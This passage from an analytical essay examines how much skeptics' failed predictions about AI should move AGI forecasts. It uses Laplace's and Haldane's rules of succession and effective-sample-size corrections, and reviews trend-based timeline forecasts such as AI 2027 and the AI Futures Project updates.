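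The rule also assumes the forecaster knows nothing else that matters. Laplace used it to put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one, based on 5,000 years of sunrises. People have ridiculed him for this ever since, but Zabell points out that he immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what causes day and night. Richard Price, who published Bayes's work after his death, had similarly warned that such calculations "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature".

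Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, called the probabilities given by the rule "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise. With AI, other knowledge can also lower them. For example, a model still can't find unrecorded events in a family's history, no matter how many other doubts about AI have proved wrong.

*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to the assumption that all rates are equally likely, because it makes a rate between 0% and 0.01% no more likely than one between 34.56% and 34.57%, although many processes succeed only in rare cases. A reader could instead start from Caplan's view that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise. Suppose the reader gives this view as much weight as a record of twenty doubts, only one of which failed. If ten more doubts then fail in a row, the reader would put the probability that the next one fails at 11/30,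 or about 37%.

In 1932, the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane gave a 50% chance to the hypothesis that a pattern has no exceptions, and spread the other 50% evenly over all the possible rates. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, show that after *n* cases without an exception, the chance of an exception in the next case is 1/(*n* + 2)². After ten failures in ten claims, this is 1/144, so the next claim has a 99.3% chance of failing.

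So even for a perfectly random sample, the answer could be 37%, 92% or 99%, depending on the starting point. Haldane's starting point would be hard to defend for doubts about AI in general, since some of them have already proved correct by their deadlines. It is more reasonable for a narrow class, such as doubts about whether AI will pass a particular kind of school exam.

### Failures with a shared cause

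Laplace's rule treats each failed prediction as a separate test of the skeptics. But suppose all ten predictions failed because developers made models larger. The skeptics were then wrong about one thing, the effect of scaling, so their ten mistakes should count for less than ten unrelated ones.

*The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* (Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2009) explains how to make this adjustment. One of its examples is a study that repeatedly measured the skulls of 50 rats. Measuring one rat five times reveals less about rats in general than measuring five rats once each. If every pair of observations has a correlation of ρ, then *n* observations give as much information about the average as *n*/(1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) independent ones. The formula also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a prediction failed.

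With a correlation of 0.5, ten failures count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent failures. Using 1.8 for both *s* and *n* in Laplace's rule lowers the chance that the next doubt will fail from 92% to about 74%. This is only a rough adjustment, because Laplace did not design his rule for fractions of a claim.

Adding more failures would hardly raise the estimate. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent failures never exceeds two, even with a thousand failures, so the estimate never exceeds 75%. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, make the more general point that several dependent sources of information are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

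Nobody has measured the correlation between skeptics' failures, and it probably varies from pair to pair, because larger models did more to refute some doubts and reinforcement learning did more to refute others. Suppose instead that the correlation is 0.5 between one failure and the next, 0.25 between failures two places apart, and so on. Under another formula from Faes and colleagues, ten failures then count as four independent ones, and Laplace's rule gives 5/6, or about 83%. A list that covers several years and several causes is therefore better evidence than an equally long list of doubts that all failed when one new model came out.

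A shared cause can also be a reason to expect the next doubt to fail. If scaling refuted all ten doubts and is still working, it will probably refute an eleventh of the same kind. But that forecast depends mainly on whether scaling will keep working, and ten failures with a single cause are much weaker evidence of that than they seem.

### Eight more doubts

Some forecasts require many doubts to fail. Suppose that ten randomly chosen doubts have all failed and that eight more stand in the way of some achievement. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance that all eight will fail is 11/19, or about 58%. Laplace's rule gives the next doubt an 11/12 chance of failing, but using that figure for all eight gives (11/12)⁸, or about 50%, which is too low.

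The two answers differ because 11/12 is an estimate that would rise with each further failure. If the next doubt fails, the record becomes eleven out of eleven, and the doubt after that has a 12/13 chance of failing. The chance that all eight fail is therefore 11/12 × 12/13 × ... × 18/19, which simplifies to 11/19. Raising 11/12 to the eighth power would be right only if the failure rate were known to be exactly 11/12.

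The starting assumptions matter much more than this correction. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a formula for several future cases under Haldane's approach. By that formula, the chance that all eight doubts fail is about 96%.

A shared cause makes a past run of failures less informative, but it also makes a future run more likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that whatever has driven recent progress will continue. If it does, each of the eight doubts has a 95% chance of failing, and if not, each has a 20% chance. Any single doubt then has an 80% chance of failing, and the chance that all eight fail is about 53%. If the doubts were independent, each with the same 80% chance, the chance that all eight fail would be only about 17%.

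None of these figures gives a date, because Laplace's rule counts claims rather than years. The 58% would be the same whether the eight doubts took two years or a century to fail.

Another problem with treating each year as a trial is that the answer depends on how the forecaster divides the time. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* addresses this problem. Suppose a machine has run for one year without breaking down. If a year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance that the machine will break down in the coming year. If each month counts as a trial, the chance of a breakdown in that same year is 12/25, or 48%.

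### Different futures, same past

Suppose one forecaster in December 2026 says AI progress will continue at its recent pace for years, and another says it will stall in 2027. The two forecasts fit everything that has happened so far equally well, including GPT-4's A on Caplan's midterm. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a reader who thought the forecasts equally likely before looking at the skeptics' record should still think so afterward.

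Evidence can fit a hypothesis and still make it less likely. Orloff and Bloom discuss a crime at which two people left blood, one of type O and the other of type AB. A suspect called Oliver has type O, like 60% of the local population, while 1% have type AB. If Oliver was there with one unknown person, the chance of finding these two types is 1%, because the other person must have type AB. If two unknown people were there, the chance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 1.2%. The blood therefore makes it slightly less likely that Oliver was there, even though his type matches one of the traces.

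Choosing between the two forecasts about AI requires an assumption about why the skeptics were wrong. If they consistently underestimate what existing methods can do, and those methods can still improve a lot, progress will probably continue. But if they were wrong because computing power could grow cheaply for a decade, progress may slow once adding more becomes too expensive. Both explanations predict the same failures, so we can't tell from the failures which is right. Evidence about costs, or about how much each increase in computing power improves models, would be more useful.

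A forecaster could instead assume that the chance of a stall is the same every year. If there has been no stall in the 14 years since 2012, Laplace's rule gives a 1/16 chance, or about 6%, of one in the next year. But this calculation uses the record of AI progress rather than of the skeptics' predictions. Its assumption is also doubtful, since a shortage of money, chips or electricity could make a stall more likely in some years.

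### What a refuted objection leaves behind

Refuting a bad objection to a claim removes a reason for doubt without giving any new reason to believe the claim. Suppose a driver thinks an old bridge has a 50% chance of holding a truck. A friend says that one of its bolts has rusted through, so the driver lowers the estimate to 20%. If an inspector then finds that the bolt is sound, the estimate should return to 50% but go no higher, because the inspector has checked only the bolt.

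Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, makes the general point in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* that a theory should "make sense on its own terms" and not merely as a refutation of nonsense.

The AI cases are more complicated because a working system often refuted the objection. GPT-4's answer to LeCun's question about the object on the table disproved his claim and was also evidence of what such models can do. That evidence would have been just as strong if LeCun had never made the claim. A reader who has already taken GPT-4's abilities into account should not count the same evidence again because a skeptic was wrong.

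Skeptics' mistakes are nevertheless a reason to give less weight to their next warning. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that people make some claims whether or not they have good evidence. It compares a Mormon archaeologist who reports that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites with another who reports that Zulus descend from Aboriginal Australians. The claims sound equally implausible, but the archaeologist's religion is a reason to expect the first even without new evidence, so the second deserves more attention.

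The same reasoning applies to warnings that AI progress is about to stall. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of a stall next year, and then a skeptic predicts one. If skeptics are four times as likely to predict a stall when one is coming as when one isn't, the reader should raise the estimate to about 31%. If they predict a stall every year, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate should stay at 10%. The estimate should fall below 10% only if skeptics are more likely to predict a stall when none is coming than when one is.

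A weak objection can sometimes be evidence for the view it attacks. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoner’s Dilemma* advises readers to ask whether an argument is stronger or weaker than they expected, and to become less confident in its conclusion if it is weaker. A commenter on *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* similarly notes that when many motivated people look for evidence and find very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist.

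Many capable people have looked for a fundamental limit on deep learning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that such a limit exists. The reader also thinks the chance that researchers would have found a convincing argument for it by now is 50% if it exists and 10% if it doesn't. If they have found none, the chance of a limit falls to about 36%. That drop is real, but it depends on how good the whole search was, and ten bad objections chosen for ridicule are weak evidence of how good the best one is.

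### Arguments and reputations

A skeptic's record matters less once a reader can evaluate the skeptic's reasons. In Yudkowsky's terms, argument "screens off" authority. One piece of evidence screens off another when the second adds no information once you know the first.

He illustrates the idea with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night matters only by affecting whether the sprinkler is running.

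Expert opinion works in a similar way. True claims tend to have good evidence, which tends to convince experts, so an expert's belief is a sign that good evidence exists. But a reader who has seen and understood all the evidence can learn little more from the expert's reputation. In Yudkowsky's example, a famous geologist and a teenager with a criminal record each make a surprising claim about rocks. The geologist is much more believable at first, but has only a slight advantage if both then present equally good technical arguments with references that check out.

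Readers who understand a skeptic's reasons, or a booster's calculation about computing power, can therefore judge them without knowing how LeCun's predictions turned out.

This works only for readers who understand the argument, and people often overestimate how well they do. Yudkowsky himself says that reputation never becomes completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and may rely on judgment that took thirty years to develop. For a reader who can't follow a technical argument about neural networks, the track record of the person making it may be among the best evidence available.

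### Errors in one direction

Repeated mistakes can also show that a forecaster is miscalibrated, meaning their stated confidence doesn't match how often their predictions come true. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure of each of ten unrelated claims. If that confidence is justified, about one claim should fail, and the chance that four or more fail is about 1.3%. Four failures would therefore be good evidence of overconfidence.

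The right correction may still be modest. If six of the ten claims came true, a reader might treat the skeptic's next "90%" as roughly 60%, which would make the claim more likely to be right than wrong. This calculation requires a fair sample of the skeptic's claims and a stated confidence for each, and lists of famous mistakes usually provide neither.

The direction of the errors matters too. If forecasts are equally likely to be too fast or too slow, the chance that ten independent ones will all be too slow is about one in 1,000, so a run like that would be strong evidence of a bias. But if the ten forecasts have so much in common that they count as only two independent ones, the chance is about one in four. A reader should then suspect a bias but correct for it cautiously.

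Readers may share such a bias, which limits how far they can rely on arguments instead of reputations. A commenter on *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* notes that when a mistake is common, people should also be suspicious of their own reasoning on the subject. Experts can be biased in this way too, as Litt found. If arguments of a certain kind have often convinced well-informed people who turned out to be wrong, readers should be somewhat less sure of a new argument of that kind, even if they find it convincing.

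Boosters deserve the same scrutiny as skeptics. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines Yudkowsky's expectation of a very rapid takeoff. It argues that high confidence in this would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments for it had significant gaps and did not address many possible counterarguments. This criticism concerns the reasons available at the time, so it would still apply if a rapid takeoff eventually happened.

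## What does the record add to forecasts of when AGI arrives?

Skeptics' failed predictions add little to a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Unlike a measured trend, they contain no rate of progress, so forecasters can't derive a date from them. At most, they are a reason to adjust a date estimated another way.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses trends to predict when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains one of the group's methods, which starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was that they worked twice as fast with AI as without it, and that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) was doubling every five months. He took an Automated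 Coder to mean a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

That date depends heavily on the starting speedup. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

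### What a trend forecast needs

A trend forecast has to extrapolate a quantity that tracks the goal. METR's time horizon is a common choice, but Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years of work to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He thought horizons were doubling every four months, so this change alone brought his date forward by about six months.

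For the trend to continue, its inputs also have to keep growing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a 170-day doubling time to project that models would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. The projection was given with low confidence, partly because growth in computing power would probably slow near the end of that period.

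Finally, forecasters need a reason to expect the rate to hold. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about three and a half months for recent models. The four years in Redwood Research's forecast contain about 8.6 doublings, which would take five years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one. The forecast date could therefore be August 2030 or early 2028, depending on which models the forecaster uses to measure the trend.

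### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Aschenbrenner's essay is the best-known forecast of this kind. *Retrospective Book Review* describes how a group of friends spent two and a half months in 2025 reading it and checking its predictions. The review found that his forecasts from trendlines had held up well and models had clearly overtaken many college graduates at homework and exams, but agents that act on the open internet still mostly failed.

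The review also said Aschenbrenner was probably wrong that the lull in base models after GPT-4 would be temporary, because GPT-4.5 had been underwhelming. OpenAI's figures have since shown that the lull ended in early 2026, so he was right.

Nathan Delisle checked the arithmetic in Aschenbrenner's essay in June 2025 and found rough support for its estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, though individual models were off the trend by up to a factor of about three. Reviewers in the first half of 2026, who used Claude for much of the research, found that investment had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. One reviewer thought his clearest error was predicting that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. The best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading American models. Aschenbrenner may have meant only that the very best models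 would stay proprietary, which they have.

In March 2026 another review called his revenue forecast his clearest miss. He had expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate then was $60 billion. But mid-2026 had not yet arrived, and OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level by July. If he meant the revenue of a single company, he was still too optimistic.

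His central forecast, an AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher by the end of 2027, has another year to come true. His correct forecasts so far are mostly about inputs such as computation and spending, which support the date only if computation turns into ability as he assumed. *Retrospective Book Review* asks whether he would be vindicated if the ability arrived through "unhobbling" alone. He would be partly right, since he forecast such gains, but his count of orders of magnitude would not explain why the date was correct.

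### How fast *AI 2027* has come true

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might go from unreliable agents in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, somewhat faster than the authors expected.

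In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated how fast each quantity it predicted for 2025 had moved compared with its path in the story. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in, and their August update put it at 70–90%.

The early results were mixed. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

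The overall percentage depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66% in February, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. On METR's time horizon, progress was 104% as fast as one curve from the graders' own model, but only 66% as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The graders were assessing their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet that others can check.

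If progress continues at a constant fraction of the predicted pace, dividing the predicted number of months by that fraction gives the new dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70–90%, it would start between March and October 2027 and finish between spring 2028 and spring 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even the 65% calculation gave dates that were too early, because growth in computing power and staff would slow down. Their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

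In November the group revised its forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this implies that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. The forecasters had been somewhat reassured in August that three methods gave similar dates, but this result still surprised them. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

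The conclusion relies heavily on METR's estimate, which METR said could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposed a different explanation in November. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same improvement later, in which case its progress might continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

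### When the line bends

Forecasts that assume a constant rate of progress fail when the rate changes, as it did in pretraining this year. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. In their fit, the error in predicting text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

GPT-4 scored about 0.91 in March 2023, and the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results scored about 0.76. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken almost seven years, until around the start of 2030, but OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026.

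Extending the new line would be risky too. A model that started at 0.76 and improved at the new rate would reach zero, the score of a perfect predictor, in less than five years. No model can predict every token of text it hasn't seen, so the line has to flatten before then. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the problems Pachocki acknowledged.

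The acceleration may also be a one-time recovery. The LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Averaged over the stall and the recovery, the fall since GPT-4 is about 0.043 a year, twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. gw argues that others should have to rule out this explanation, but doesn't claim it is certain.

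It is also unclear how closely pretraining error tracks general ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same error but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, error fell sharply, but general capability indexes showed no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

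Even the speedup of 2024 appeared in only three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The fourth, based on a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, so a forecaster who had chosen it would have seen a straight line throughout.

### Correcting a date for past errors

The skeptics' record adds little to a forecast that already uses these trends, because the trend data include the capabilities that proved the skeptics wrong. The best remaining use of the record is to adjust the forecasts of someone who has repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress.

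Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster's median date for AGI is December 2036, ten years away. She then finds that earlier milestones arrived in half the time she had expected. If she expects to be wrong by the same factor again, she should halve the ten years and move her median to December 2031. If many of her misses had one cause, such as the success of reasoning training, she might apply only part of the correction. For example, dividing the ten years by the square root of two gives about seven years, or early 2034.

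But she may have measured her error badly. Suppose she gave each of ten milestones a median of five years, and two years later she checks only those that have already happened. Each of these arrived at least two and a half times as fast as she predicted, so her forecasts seem far too slow. But if her medians were exactly right, and each milestone had the same chance of arriving in every year until it did, about a quarter of them would be expected to arrive within two years. Correcting for this apparent error would make a good forecast worse, so she also needs to count the milestones that are still open.

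She would also overcorrect if she had already moved her median from 2046 to 2036 because of the same misses, since halving the remaining time would count them twice. Todd says he had corrected his two main errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward. Shifting his later forecasts toward faster progress because of the earlier errors would probably have made them worse. The only forecast he thinks may prove too optimistic is his median of $225 billion in annualized revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

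Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 in November, when events seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario. A year later he expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. These milestones aren't identical, but he had clearly reversed direction. Moving his date later was reasonable given the evidence, but it took him away from the view he holds now.

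A correction to a forecast should also be based on the forecaster's own errors. LeCun's mistake about the object on the table doesn't show that Kokotajlo's dates are too late. If anything, *AI 2027* had mostly overestimated the pace of progress when its authors graded its quantitative predictions.

### Counting attempts to build AGI

Forecasters can derive dates from a different record, that of how long people have tried and failed to build AGI. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed semi-informative priors, which use this record to estimate the chance of AGI. The method extends Laplace's rule of succession to attempts that have all failed so far. If a forecaster would have given the first attempt a chance *f* of success, then after *n* failures the next attempt has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1/*f*). Setting *f* to one half gives Laplace's rule.

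Davidson thought one half was far too high for a project as ambitious as AGI. Based on comparisons with other ambitious research goals, he chose a central value of 1 in 300 for the first year. He started the count in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. After 70 years without AGI, the formula gives a chance of 1 in 370 for the next year and about 2.6% for the next ten years. The result depends heavily on *f*, since Laplace's rule would give about 12% for the same ten years.

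Counting attempts by calendar year also ignores how much the effort has grown, so Davidson tried counting them by the amount of research and computation. If the next ten years contained as many attempts as the past 70, the chance of success in that decade would rise from 2.6% to about 16%, with *f* still at 1 in 300. After combining several versions of the calculation, he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%.

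Davidson called these estimates only semi-informative because he deliberately left out what AI can already do. They are a starting point for someone who knows only when the work began and how fast it has grown. Anyone who also knows that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem has much better evidence than the number of years since 1956. Davidson's method also doesn't use skeptics' predictions, because the failures he counts are those of people trying to build AGI.

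### What recent forecasters rely on

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, along with figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top 10% of coding agent users went from spending about $1,000 a day on the agents to more than $7,000 over the summer. The spending figures measure how much the researchers used the agents rather than how much useful work they got from them.

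Patel's other main reason is mathematics. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know which method trains a better model. In his view, AI could find such a method by persistently trying combinations of existing ideas, without new theory. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this view, because their agents could do the engineering but gave up too early on promising directions.

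Patel recalls how quickly AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, and two years ago he himself asked why models weren't making discoveries. But he bases his forecast on measurements of AI's contribution to research and an argument about what that research requires. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models lack basic learning abilities.

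Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Moving from 20% to 50% would require evidence that is four times as likely if this feedback loop is coming as if it isn't. Skeptics' past mistakes are about equally likely either way, so they can't settle the disagreement.

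Erdil's reasons concern how economies change. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier podcast episode, he and Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. Full automation is also a harder target than the ability to do every task. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 2116 for the first and 2047 for the second. Part of the gap between 2030 and 2040 may therefore arise because Patel and Erdil are forecasting different things. Erdil also made predictions that people can soon check. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

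*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published in Lawfare in August, is the earliest of the three arguments and the only one that directly addresses the record of failed skeptics. Kannegieter replied to Aschenbrenner that deep learning had not overcome every obstacle, since problems with reasoning, training data and hallucinations had persisted. He did not consider any of them unsolvable, but he thought they made AGI by 2027 unlikely.

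Much of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that language models "can't reason", noting that GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of calculations right once the numbers reached five digits. He also said scale would not be enough without further innovation. The first reasoning models came out the following month, so he was right about the need for a new technique but badly wrong about how long it would take.

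Kannegieter's answer to Aschenbrenner's AlphaGo example has held up better. He pointed out that most tasks, unlike Go, have no clear win or loss to learn from, and this is still an obstacle in open-ended research. Hallucinations have also persisted, and a research agent that builds on its own false results can waste a lot of work. But we can't predict when AGI will arrive from these obstacles alone, any more than we can from the skeptics' failures. To make a forecast from them, Kannegieter would have needed to measure how quickly they were shrinking.
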